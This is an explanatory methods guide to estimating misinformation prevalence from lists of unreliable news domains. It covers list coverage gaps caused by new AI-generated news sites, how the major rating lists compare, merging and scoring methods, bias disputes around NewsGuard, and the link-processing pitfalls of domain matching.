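# Measuring misinformation with lists of unreliable news domains, and the bias from new sites the lists miss

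## What a domain list measures

Misinformation usually means false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. Checking individual claims to measure how much of it people post and read online takes a very long time, so since the 2016 US presidential election many researchers have used domain lists instead. A domain list is a curated set of website domains, such as example.com, each with a rating or label for the reliability of the outlet behind it. Researchers collect links from social media posts, or records of the pages people visited, and count how many lead to domains rated or labeled unreliable. Much of the evidence on how far misinformation spreads, and on whether it is rising or falling, comes from these counts.

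### Why researchers rate sites and not articles

Professional fact-checks often come out days or weeks after the article they concern, and most false stories never get one, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) note in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. During the 2021 state elections in India, fact-checkers ran a tip line where WhatsApp users could send suspicious claims, and took 2.92 days on average to publish an answer (*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, 2025). Crowds work somewhat faster. Through Community Notes, users of X (formerly Twitter) can write corrections to posts and vote on them. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers about 30,000 notes on health posts, found a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for the voting. It also found that 87.9% of the notes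 never got enough votes for a verdict either way.

A post may get most of its spread before fact-checkers reach a verdict on its claim. Partly for this reason, Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rate the source of a post. When a platform recommends a new post, no verdict on its claim exists, but a rating of the site it links to may.

Fact-checks are also few compared with the number of posts a study may need to classify. *FACTors* (Altuncu, 2025) collected 117,993 English-language reports that 39 fact-checking organisations published between 1995 and 2025, while *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) used about 58 million tweets. The number of active fact-checking projects is also falling. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024.

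Fact-checkers look for claims that many people have shared, or that the public has an interest in seeing rebutted quickly. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out that the claims they check are therefore not a random sample of the claims people make. The number of claims they debunk can't show how common misinformation is, even with ten times as many fact-checkers.

Links are much easier to work with because a program can extract them from millions of posts, expand the shortened ones, reduce each to its domain and look the domain up in a table. Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer (2020), in *Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak*, did this for tweets about the coronavirus, having ruled out expert fact-checking as "extremely time consuming". Their table held 570 domains from four earlier studies. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S.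 voter behavior characterizations* uses a list of 570 domains, built the same way, for a different question about voters. Any number of studies can reuse a site's rating, and *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* offers 11,520 ratings for that purpose.

### What the label covers

Researchers who use domain lists practise source-level labelling, which gives every article the rating of the site that published it without checking the article itself. This assumes that fakeness is a property of the publisher rather than the story. *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation* presents this explicitly as an assumption that is attractive because it scales.

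*Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) defines unreliable sites more carefully. Each site has some probability that an article from it contains misinformation, and sites where this happens frequently are labeled "unreliable". Two sites could therefore carry the same label even if 30 of every 100 articles were false on one and 90 of every 100 on the other. Every link to either site would then count as misinformation.

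A link to a low-quality site is often a link to a true story. Aslett and colleagues had six professional fact-checkers judge popular articles at about the time of publication. In their first experiment, participants evaluated true articles from low-quality sources 2,782 times and false or misleading articles from any source 2,275 times. These were popular articles, so the proportion may not hold for everything such sites publish.

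Domain lists also miss some misinformation. A false story in a respectable newspaper counts as reliable, and a false claim in the text of a post, or in an image or video, isn't counted at all. The ratings also measure more than falsehood. NewsGuard, a company that supplies ratings for many of these studies, scores news sites out of 100 and sets its pass mark at 60. Only 22 of the 100 points depend on whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, according to *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*. Others are for practices such as correcting errors and disclosing who owns the site.

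In studies that use domain lists, "misinformation" nearly always means traffic to unreliable domains. An unreliable domain is a news or information site that raters judge to repeatedly publish false or misleading content. Many papers use "fake news site" or "low-credibility source" to mean much the same thing. Prevalence is the share of links, views or visits that go to unreliable domains.

Every list leaves out much of the web, and a site that a list does not rate, whether reliable or not, is an unlisted domain. Even after setting aside links to social media and search engines, *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* found ratings for only 20% to 60% of the links that members of the US Congress posted. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Wikipedia with Elon Musk's rival encyclopedia Grokipedia, found no rating for most of the citations on either. The unrated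 domains that Angermaier and colleagues met most often included several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. A missing rating is therefore not evidence that a site is reliable or unreliable. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an open list of 2,672 problem domains, instructs users to treat any site not on it as unknown.

Coverage is the share of all links or visits to unreliable domains that go to domains on the list. This is narrower than the share of links with a rating. Researchers can't measure it directly from the data because the total includes traffic to unreliable sites that no rater has reviewed yet.

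### Ten links

A small invented case puts numbers to these terms. It involves an AI content site, meaning a website that presents itself as news while generative AI writes most of its articles, with little human editing. Such a site need not publish falsehoods, but this one does so repeatedly. A researcher collects ten links:

| Links | Destination | Rating on the list | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
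| 3 | Established unreliable sites | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| 5 | Well-known news outlets | Reliable | Reliable |
| 1 | A small regional newspaper | None | Reliable |
| 1 | An AI content site, one month old | None | Unreliable |

Four of the ten links go to unreliable domains, so the true prevalence is 4/10, or 40%. The researcher can identify only three of them. If she keeps all ten links in the denominator, she reports 3/10, or 30%. If she drops the two links without a rating, as Angermaier and colleagues did in their analyses of news quality, she reports 3/8, or 37.5%. Coverage, the share of unreliable links she can identify, is 3/4, or 75%.

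Dropping the unrated links brings her estimate closer to the true share here, but only by luck. If both unlisted sites had been reliable, the true share would have been 30% and her estimate of 37.5% would have been too high.

The choice of denominator matters a good deal in real data. Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020), in *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, counted 138,026 links to low-quality sources in tweets from June 2017, 463,409 to news sites and 924,063 to everything else. Low-quality sources make up about 9% of the whole and about 23% once "everything else" drops out. (Both figures run high, because a source with two labels, such as "conspiracy" and "clickbait", counts twice.)

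### Supply, sharing and exposure

Studies with "misinformation" in the title may be counting quite different things, and a site missing from the list does different damage to each.

Supply is the number of unreliable sites, or of articles on them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured supply in *Generative propaganda* by following DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its daily output of articles rose 2.4-fold after its operators began using a language model in September 2023. That increase does not show whether more people read the site. In the ten-link case, the list holds three of the four unreliable sites, so a count of sites is a quarter too low even if the fourth has no readers.

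A sharing figure measures what people post. Yang and colleagues found that links to their 570 domains made up 0.89% of the tweets in their coronavirus sample, close to the 0.98% for the New York Times alone. The 30% in the ten-link case is also a sharing figure.

Engagement adds other users' reactions, meaning likes, replies and reposts, and the type of reaction matters. Li and Gao compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for tweets linking to high-credibility ones. A study that counted only replies would rank the two kinds of site differently from one that counted only likes.

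Exposure is what people see, measured as views of a post or visits to a site. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* is about exposure, since it covers how people reach unreliable sites from search engines. Sharing and exposure can differ within a single dataset. Angermaier and colleagues compared randomly chosen users of X with the better-connected accounts those users had retweeted. The two groups shared news of nearly the same quality, with median NewsGuard scores of 90 and 91.25. But low-quality news from the well-connected accounts got far more views, because their audiences were about 175 times as large.

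The effect of a missing site then depends on its audience. If nine of the ten links get 100 views each and the AI content site gets only 10, the true share of views going to unreliable domains is 310 out of 910, or 34%. The list yields 300 out of 910, or 33%, so the omission hardly matters. If the AI site's story instead goes viral and collects 1,100 views, the true share is 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%, while the list yields 15%.

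The last common quantity is reach, the share of people who saw at least one unreliable site. Some studies of sharing instead compute the share who posted at least one such link. Suppose five people saw two of the ten links each, and three of them each saw one established unreliable site. If one of those three saw the AI site's link, true and measured reach are both 60%. If one of the other two saw it, true reach is 80% but measured reach is still 60%. Reach is therefore fairly robust to missing new sites as long as they draw the same readers as old ones. That is plausible for partisan sites, since earlier work finds exposure to them concentrated in a minority of users. It is less plausible for AI content sites that get readers through Google's recommendations, as many do according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026).

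### The list has a date

A domain list is a snapshot of raters' judgments on a given date. After that date, unreliable sites close, change their names and reopen, a process called site turnover, and people's links follow them. Suppose that a year before the ten links, the AI content site did not exist, and the person who now links to it linked to a fourth established site instead. Prevalence is 40% in both years. A researcher who uses a fixed list, meaning one snapshot for the whole period, measures 40% in the first year and 30% in the second, and reports that misinformation has fallen by a quarter. The apparent fall is entirely due to the age of her list. A newer list does not solve the problem, because it may lack sites from earlier years. Nikolov and colleagues kept a 2017 list for their 2017 tweets because many of the sources active then had since fallen out of use. The age of the domains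 in CRED-1 gives an idea of how far lists lag behind new sites. Its contents date from February 2026, when the median domain was 14 years old and the youngest with a known registration date was nearly 11 months old.

Generative AI makes the problem more pressing because it has made new sites cheap to build and run. In The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), a NewsGuard employee describes paying a freelancer to build an automated local news site, which took two days. The site rewrote other outlets' articles to favour one Senate candidate and, after a small change to its instructions, the opponent. The estimated running cost was about $5 a month for hosting and $3 or less for 50 to 100 articles a day. The freelancer said he had already built more than 500 such sites. A journalist at 404 Media paid $365.63 for something similar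 in 2024 and published 53 articles with it in one day.

Cheap sites are also easy to replace. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly set up several similar sites. Raters who list an exposed site may therefore be adding an address that its owners are about to abandon. Jordaan reports that Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 French AI-generated news sites, and that fewer than 300 operators run most of them.

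NewsGuard had counted 840 AI content sites in 2024, according to *AI "News" Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (2024). By March 2026 it had found 3,006 and was adding 300 to 500 a month (NewsGuard, 2026). Some of that rise may reflect better detection, since NewsGuard now uses specialist software to find the sites, and many of them may have almost no readers. But at the March 2026 rate, NewsGuard finds as many new AI content sites every five to nine months as there are domains in CRED-1.

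## Choose or build a list

A researcher first has to choose a list or compile one. The lists in common use differ in size, price, the countries they cover and their criteria for adding a site. Some compilers add a site after a fact-checker has debunked its stories, others after it has drawn a large audience or a reader has reported it. All of this takes time, and a site with few readers may never qualify.

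### The lists from 2016 and 2017

Journalists and fact-checkers compiled the first widely used lists around the 2016 US presidential election. BuzzFeed News searched for the false stories with the most engagement on Facebook and named the sites behind them, a little over 200. The American fact-checkers PolitiFact and FactCheck.org listed sites where they had found fabricated stories. PolitiFact's list grew to more than 300 sites, and FactCheck.org's had about 60. Melissa Zimdars, a media scholar at Merrimack College, wrote a handout for students in November 2016 that became OpenSources, a public database of more than 800 sites.

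Entries in OpenSources carry tags such as "fake", "conspiracy", "clickbait", "bias" and "satire", so users have to decide which tags count as unreliable. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, accepted nine tags, including bias and satire. They kept satire because many sites that publish fabricated news call themselves satirical, and because readers sometimes mistake a viral joke for news. Their list therefore included The Onion, a humour site.

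Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, built on these lists and added tiers for different degrees of confidence. They looked for outlets that "lack the news media's editorial norms and processes" (quoted in Chicago Policy Review's *How Fake News Spreads on Twitter*). Their black tier holds sites that fact-checkers, journalists or other academics had already listed as publishers of fabricated stories. For the red and orange tiers, they started from sites that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had identified as sources of questionable claims, and judged each by hand. They put sites such as Infowars in the red tier because their falsehoods clearly came from a flawed editorial process, and used orange when the annotators were less sure.

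Tweets from their panel of 16,442 US voters linked to 171 black, 64 red and 65 orange sites. With these tiers, a researcher can repeat an analysis without the orange sites to check whether the result depends on the doubtful cases. But a site enters any of the tiers only after a fact-checker or journalist has noticed it.

### Raters who keep adding sites

The compilers of the 2016–2017 lists stopped updating them long ago. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, still adds entries and has reviewed about 10,000 sources. Its reviewers grade factual reporting on a scale from "very high" to "very low". Anyone can look up its reviews for free and request reviews of sites it lacks. Iffy+, a free list compiled by Barrett Golding, combines the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check grades lowest with lists from several fact-checkers. Academic studies have used versions of Iffy+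 with several hundred domains.

NewsGuard runs the most elaborate operation. Its analysts score each site on nine criteria, which NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* defines in detail:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Publishes little or no false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors regularly and openly | 12.5 |
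| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

Every criterion is pass or fail, so a site gets all of a criterion's points or none. NewsGuard used to mark sites below its pass mark of 60 with a red icon and all others with a green one, but according to its *Note to Users*, readers now see the score itself. Researchers often still split sites at 60.

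The 60-point cut-off can misclassify sites if the aim is to find publishers of falsehoods. Suppose a site regularly publishes false stories but discloses its owners, authors and advertising, and corrects some of its errors. It fails the 22-point criterion, and probably the 18-point one too, since NewsGuard gives repeated falsehood as a reason for failing both. If it passes everything else, it scores exactly 60 and counts as reliable. An opinion site that publishes nothing false can still count as unreliable. If it mixes news with comment, issues no corrections, and does not name its owner, editor or authors, it loses 12.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 + 5 + 5 = 42.5 points and scores 57.5.

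NewsGuard publishes its verdict on each criterion alongside a site's total score. A researcher who wants only sites that publish falsehoods could therefore ignore the total and select those that fail the 22-point criterion.

NewsGuard chooses what to rate mainly by popularity. According to NewsGuard, its ratings cover the sources that account for about 95% of engagement with news in nine countries, and it identifies them with data from services that track online activity. It counts more than 35,000 sources, a total that appears to include television, podcasts and social media accounts as well as websites. Analysts also add influential smaller sites, sites whose owners ask for a rating, and unrated sites whose stories suddenly spread widely.

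At NewsGuard, an analyst writes a review of each site and contacts the owner for comment if the site seems likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then read the review. NewsGuard has about 50 analysts and aims to refresh every rating at least once a year. That comes to 700 sources per analyst, or about three per working day, before anyone rates a new site. Refreshing a rating is presumably much quicker than writing one, but analysts still seem to have little time left for obscure new sites.

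Two larger sets contain only sites that other raters have already judged. One is the ensemble of 11,520 domains from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. The other is *Consensus Credibility Scores* from Science Feedback, an organisation that checks scientific claims in the media.

| List | Size | Last update | What gets a site added | Access | Countries |
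|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed News | Just over 200 | 2017 | A false story that spread widely on Facebook | Free | Mainly US |
| PolitiFact | More than 300 | 2017 | Fabricated stories found by fact-checkers | Free | Mainly US |
| FactCheck.org | About 60 | 2017 | Fabricated stories found by fact-checkers | Free | Mainly US |
| OpenSources | More than 800 | 2017 | Review by Zimdars and helpers | Free | Mainly US |
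| Grinberg and colleagues | 300 in their data | 2019 | A place on an earlier list, or questionable claims traced by Snopes | Free | US |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | About 10,000 | Continuous | Editors' choice or a reader's request | Free to look up | Worldwide, mostly US |
| Iffy+ | Several hundred | Occasional | A low grade from Media Bias/Fact Check, or a place on a fact-checker's list | Free | Mainly US |
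| NewsGuard | More than 35,000 sources | Continuous | Popularity, with some exceptions | Paid licence | Nine |
| 2023 ensemble | 11,520 | 2023 | A rating in any of six sets | Free | Those of the six sets |
| Science Feedback | 24,118 | 2023 or later | A rating from any of the sources it accepts | Free on request for public-interest projects | More than 100 |

### How the entry rules treat young and small sites

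Even a successful hoax site can take a long time to get onto lists. Ending the Fed opened in March 2016 and, by BuzzFeed's count, published four of the ten false election stories with the most Facebook engagement in the last three months of the campaign. Shao and colleagues consulted twelve lists from journalists, fact-checkers and academics, and only OpenSources included the site. They began collecting links to it on 20 December 2016, six weeks after the election. They added 50 of their 120 sites that month, so their data on the campaign covers only the other 70.

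If a list adds sites only after fact-checks, a site's listing can be delayed at every step. One of its stories has to spread, a fact-checker has to pick that story and publish a verdict, and then somebody has to update the list. A site that publishes a hundred articles a day with forty readers each may never have a story spread far enough to be checked. Science Feedback acknowledges that popular sites attract more scrutiny whatever their standards, so when it turns fact-checks of individual articles into a score for the whole site, it divides by the site's monthly visitors.

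Rating only popular sites can leave out a large share of misinformation while leaving out very little news. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 engagements with news are with rated sites, and 40 of those 950 are with unreliable domains. If 25 of the other 50 are also with unreliable domains, the list covers 40/65, or 62%, of engagement with unreliable domains. If only 5 are, it covers 40/45, or 89%. In both cases the list covers 95% of engagement with news.

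The Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025) reports that the Hub's Jula Lühring and colleagues searched by hand for US, UK and German news sites missing from NewsGuard's database and found almost none with substantial traffic. This is reassuring for a study of visits to individual big sites, but much less so for one that includes small sites, because thousands of missing ones might together attract a sizeable audience.

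For a site to be reported through a reader request, someone has to come across it, doubt it, and know that Media Bias/Fact Check takes requests. This works better for partisan sites, which soon attract opponents who will make a request, than for AI content sites that people visit once after tapping a recommended headline, which probably don't.

NewsGuard has two exceptions that help with new sites. If an operator moves the same content to a new domain, analysts track the move and transfer the rating. They also watch elections, wars and disasters for false claims from unrated sites, and try to rate such a site before its story goes viral. The first exception works only if they recognise the operator, and the second only if the story has begun to gain traction. (NewsGuard also keeps a separate tally of AI content sites.)

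Merged lists inherit all of these delays. A site that launched in 2024 cannot be in the 2023 ensemble, even if all six raters have since reviewed it.

An automated rating could avoid some of the wait for human raters. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, argue that human raters cannot keep a list complete or current. They estimate reliability from the links between news sites instead, so they can score a new site that nobody has read. They imagine a reader who clicks from site to site at random, gaining a point on reaching a known reliable site and losing one on reaching a known unreliable site. In one version, a site's score is the total the reader can expect after leaving it, with later clicks counting for less. If three-quarters of a new site's links go to known unreliable sites and the rest to known reliable ones, the first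 click contributes 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5.

Another version scores a site by the sites that link to it. This is worse for new sites, because a site without incoming links gets zero, and the method defines a score of zero or below as unreliable. Overall, the approach's estimates agree well with journalists' scores, with a rank correlation of up to 0.80 (1 would mean identical order). The approach may do less well on AI content sites, which can link to no other sites, or only to the reputable outlets whose articles they rewrite.

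### Merging lists

The simplest way to get a longer list is to take the union of several, which includes any site that appears on at least one. This gives the best coverage, but one compiler's mistake is enough to put a site on the merged list. A stricter rule, such as including only sites that appear on at least three lists, removes many of these mistakes. It also removes sites that only one compiler has noticed so far, which probably include new sites.

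Shao and colleagues tried both the union of their source lists, which has 120 sites, and a stricter list of the 65 sites that appear on at least three of them. Those 65 sites published 327,840 of the 389,569 articles in the data and received just under four-fifths of the tweets. The paper's conclusions about automated accounts held with either list. The choice would have mattered more in a study of prevalence, because the stricter list gives a figure about a fifth lower. The stricter list also kept two satire sites, ClickHole and Duffel Blog, which are each on four lists, and dropped Ending the Fed.

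Counting how many lists include a site makes sense only if the compilers worked independently. Shao and colleagues believe the compilers of their lists did. Later compilers often borrowed from earlier lists. Grinberg and colleagues, for example, drew on PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and BuzzFeed for their black tier. If a researcher merges all four lists, a site that only PolitiFact investigated can be counted twice.

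The 2023 ensemble combines scores instead of votes. Its makers put six sets of expert ratings in a table, with a row for each domain and a column for each set. Much of the table was empty because few domains have all six ratings. They filled the gaps by imputation, which predicts a domain's missing ratings from the ones it has. For example, if one rater usually scores sites 0.1 higher than another, and the stricter rater gave a site 0.3, a simple prediction for the missing score is 0.4.

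Principal component analysis then combines the six columns into one, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between domains. If z₁ to z₆ are a domain's six ratings, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₆ are the weights, the domain's aggregate score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆. Raters who broadly agree with each other get similar weights, and a rater whose scores barely correlate with the others' gets a weight near zero.

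Imputation can fill in missing ratings for a domain that at least one of the six raters reviewed, but a domain that none of them reviewed stays off the list. If only one rater reviewed a domain, its score mostly reflects that rater's opinion, even though it looks as precise as the score of a domain all six reviewed.

Science Feedback uses a simpler method that covers more domains. It accepts a list that meets three of five conditions, such as a transparent method and a commitment to non-partisanship. The accepted lists range from 13 to 11,519 domains. Staff convert each list to a scale from 0 to 1 and average the results. Every site on the blacklist of bufale.net, an Italian debunking site, gets 0, while every university in the 2023 Shanghai ranking gets 1. The resulting 24,118 domains therefore include some that are not news sites.

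Converting a list's labels into scores involves judgment. Raskrikavanje, a Serbian fact-checking site, has a "High Risk" list of outlets whose reports are of questionable truthfulness, and Science Feedback scores them 0.25. An outlet with no other ratings then counts as "generally unreliable". If the staff had chosen 0.4, it would have counted as "limited reliability".

*misinformation_domains* (Lasser, 2022) is a smaller free alternative that merges nine lists, including those of BuzzFeed, PolitiFact, Zimdars and Media Bias/Fact Check. It converts their labels to separate scales for accuracy and transparency, because on a single combined scale an honest but anonymous site could score below a dishonest one that names its owners.

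Merging lists can also go wrong. On 30 April 2019 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida that owns PolitiFact, published UnNews, an index of more than 500 unreliable news sites. Golding had compiled it from several existing lists, including OpenSources. Poynter suggested that advertisers could use it to avoid funding misinformation. Conservative outlets with working newsrooms, such as the Washington Examiner and the Washington Free Beacon, objected to being included.

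Poynter withdrew the index within days. Its editors said they had found weaknesses in the methodology and inconsistencies between the original lists and the final index. One problem was that the original lists used different criteria. An OpenSources tag of "bias" is a much milder verdict than a place on PolitiFact's list of fabricators, but the index labeled both kinds of site "unreliable". Golding's later list, Iffy+, relies heavily on Media Bias/Fact Check's grades for factual reporting, which measure a single quality.

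### What agreement between raters shows

The six sets of scores behind the 2023 ensemble correlate highly with one another. Experts who rate the same site therefore tend to give it similar scores, so a study's result should not depend much on whose scores it uses for that site.

Two lists can have highly correlated scores and still miss many unreliable sites, because the correlation covers only the sites that both lists rate. Suppose two lists have 1,000 domains each, share 100 of them and agree on the score of every shared domain. The correlation is 1, yet each list lacks 900 domains that the other has. It would still be 1 if another 5,000 unreliable sites were on neither list.

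The shared sites are also likely to be well known. A rater who can easily tell Infowars from Reuters may still struggle to rate an obscure local site.

### The charge of political bias

Agreement among experts will not persuade critics who think the experts all lean the same way. In the United States, such critics have mainly targeted NewsGuard. In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused it of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media, and said it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel".

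NewsGuard (2026) replied in a petition to the FTC that many conservative outlets outscore liberal ones. For example, Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. These pairs show that a right-leaning outlet can score well, but NewsGuard picked them, so they are weak evidence of how it treats the two sides on average.

Lühring and colleagues provide better evidence from more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. US sources had an average NewsGuard score of 57, compared with 77 in Germany and Austria, and right-leaning US sources scored lower still. The researchers attribute the gap to publishers' behaviour, because the US has many small, hyperpartisan right-wing sites that lack editorial standards and transparency and so score poorly on NewsGuard's criteria. They also found no political pattern in which sites were missing from the database, and conclude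 that bias in selecting or scoring conservative sources is unlikely.

The search for missing sites directly tests for bias in selection, at least among sites with substantial traffic. The evidence on scoring is weaker. A critic could accept every individual verdict and still object that the criteria favour outlets run like traditional newspapers. Having analysts score articles without knowing which site published them would test for bias in judging accuracy, but not in the choice of criteria. A constant bias against one side distorts comparisons of left-wing and right-wing users, but it distorts trends over time much less, unless the political mix of the links changes.

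The US government's action against NewsGuard rests on competition law, not on whether its ratings are accurate. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the company's records back to 2018, including those on its rating methods and customers. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, said the agency was investigating whether advertising companies had illegally agreed to use lists like NewsGuard's to withhold advertising from publishers.

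The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, alleging retaliation for its journalism. In April the FTC settled with three advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which did not admit wrongdoing, according to UPI. The next day the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. A federal judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm.

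NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges asked what harm the FTC had done to the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal still appeared to be pending in early December.

The FTC has meanwhile obtained an order against Havas, which puts all of the advertising agencies known as the "Big Six" under similar terms. The orders limit how agencies can use publishers' journalistic standards to steer clients' money. Researchers can still license the ratings, but the orders shrink one of the markets for them. NewsGuard also said that complying with the demand had cost more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Researchers who plan to use the ratings for several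 years should save dated copies as they go, if their licence allows it.

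## Match links to the list and compute the share

After choosing a list, a researcher uses a short program to turn millions of posts into a percentage. Mistakes in the program rarely cause an error message. It can drop links or assign them to the wrong domain and still produce a plausible percentage.

Two studies used this procedure on a large scale. *One year of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on Twitter* (Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues, 2022) measured how often tweets about vaccines linked to unreliable domains during 2021. In a September 2026 study of X, Li and Gao labeled tweets about the 2024 US election to find out how the platform's recommendation algorithm treats unreliable sources.

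### Collect the links

Researchers usually collect posts either by keyword or by account. Pierri and colleagues started with the words "covid" and "vaccine" and added terms that often appeared alongside them, for a total of almost 80 keywords. Their search returned 294,081,599 tweets containing 8,160,838 different links. More than 90% of the tweets contained "vaccine", "vaccination" or "vaccinate", so the collection was on topic. But the search may have missed a tweet that linked to an anti-vaccine article with only the words "read this". Angermaier and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling accounts and downloading everything those accounts had posted.

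Raw collections need cleaning before links are counted. Li and Gao started with 42.85 million records and removed 453,307 malformed ones and 2,096,410 duplicate tweets. Collection can also stop without anyone noticing. *MurkySky* (Reddy and Ciampaglia, 2025) describes a public tool that tracks news links on Bluesky. The program sometimes fell behind the live stream of posts and lost its connection, so the paper reports results only for June to August 2024, when it ran without a break. Such gaps show up in a plot of total posts per hour but may not in a plot of the unreliable share, because the count of unreliable links and the total fall together.

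Researchers must also decide whether to count retweets. On a typical day in the vaccine study, 89% of the tweets linking to unreliable domains were retweets, compared with 68% of those linking to mainstream news. Over the whole year, 1.5% of tweets linked to unreliable domains and 7.8% to mainstream news. Without retweets, these figures would fall to roughly 0.16% and 2.5% of the same total, and mainstream links would be about fifteen times as common as unreliable ones instead of five. Researchers should probably exclude retweets when studying what people choose to post and include them when studying what circulates.

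### Turn each link into a domain

Many links in posts are shortened, and almost every link on X passes through the platform's own shortener, t.co. Pierri and colleagues listed about 50 shortening services common in their data and sent a request to each short link to see where it led.

Their list includes services that belong to single publishers, such as nyti.ms for The New York Times and fxn.ws for Fox News. A program that expands only general services, such as bit.ly, finds no rating for nyti.ms and treats the link as unlisted. Large news organisations are more likely than small hoax sites to have their own shorteners, so this mistake removes mostly reliable links and makes unreliable domains look more common among the rated ones. When it happens, odd, very short names appear among the most frequent unlisted domains.

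Shortened links also have to be expanded before the shortener or the site behind them closes. Unreliable sites often close, so late expansion may lose more unreliable links than reliable ones. Researchers can avoid this by expanding links within days of collecting them and saving the full addresses.

The program then cuts each address down to the domain that the list would contain. These invented addresses show the usual difficulties:

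| Expanded address | Domain to look up | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| www.example.com/politics/story | example.com | www.example.com |
| amp.example.com/story | example.com | amp.example.com |
| news.example.co.uk/story | example.co.uk | co.uk |
| jane.bloghost.com/post | jane.bloghost.com | bloghost.com |

Keeping only the last two parts of the address solves the first two cases but causes the mistake in the third. Mozilla's Public Suffix List fixes that mistake by listing the endings, such as co.uk, under which people can register names.

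Hosted blogs are harder to match. If the list contains jane.bloghost.com and the program shortens every link to bloghost.com, Jane's blog never matches. If the program also shortens the entries on the list, it counts every blog on that host as unreliable, which is much worse. The safest rule is to keep the full name for known blog hosts and treat a blog as unlisted unless the list rates that particular blog. Some hosts put the author's name after the slash, so the program has to keep that part of the address too.

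A quick way to catch all these mistakes is to print the twenty most frequent domains in each group (labeled unreliable, labeled reliable and not found). A blog host or "co.uk" in any of them is easy to spot.

### Set aside platforms and search engines

A link to a YouTube video or another tweet identifies the platform but not who made the content, so a rating of the platform wouldn't measure the source's reliability. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* leaves out links to Twitter, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Google and Yahoo before matching. Yahoo also publishes news, so if the program has already reduced every address to yahoo.com, it removes the news articles along with the searches.

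Links to the platform itself can far outnumber links to rated news sites. Among the links that appeared in both of Angermaier and colleagues' samples, 98.5% had no NewsGuard rating, and most of those led to other tweets.

Some researchers analyse the platform links separately. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy*, found 171,256 links to YouTube, 2.2% of all links in their data, and collected information on the videos. In March 2022, Pierri and colleagues checked which YouTube videos in their English-language tweet data were still public. They treated the missing ones as suspicious because YouTube had been removing anti-vaccine videos.

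Over 2021, links to unreliable domains became more common, while the share of YouTube links that led to missing videos fell. Some of that fall may be due to when the videos were checked. A video from January 2021 had had fourteen months to disappear, while one from late December had had less than three. Pierri and colleagues waited at least two months after the last tweet because, by one estimate, YouTube took 41 days on average to remove such videos, but many removals could have taken longer.

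### Join the links to the list

Pierri and colleagues merged all 674 sites on Iffy+ with the 1,181 sites that NewsGuard scored at 30 or less. The merged list had 1,718 domains, so only 137 sites were on both.

That small overlap hardly affected the result. Over 86% of the tweets labeled unreliable using the merged list linked to sites on Iffy+, so the 1,044 sites found only in NewsGuard accounted for less than 14%. A few popular sites attract most of the links, and both lists included most of those sites. Of the 20 unreliable sites with the most tweets, 17 were on Iffy+. This is good evidence that the choice between these two lists mattered little for vaccine tweets in 2021, but it doesn't show how many tweets linked to sites missing from both.

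If a merged list has two rows for a site, a careless join counts each link to that site twice. Nikolov and colleagues' totals are inflated in the same way. The number of links should be the same before and after the join.

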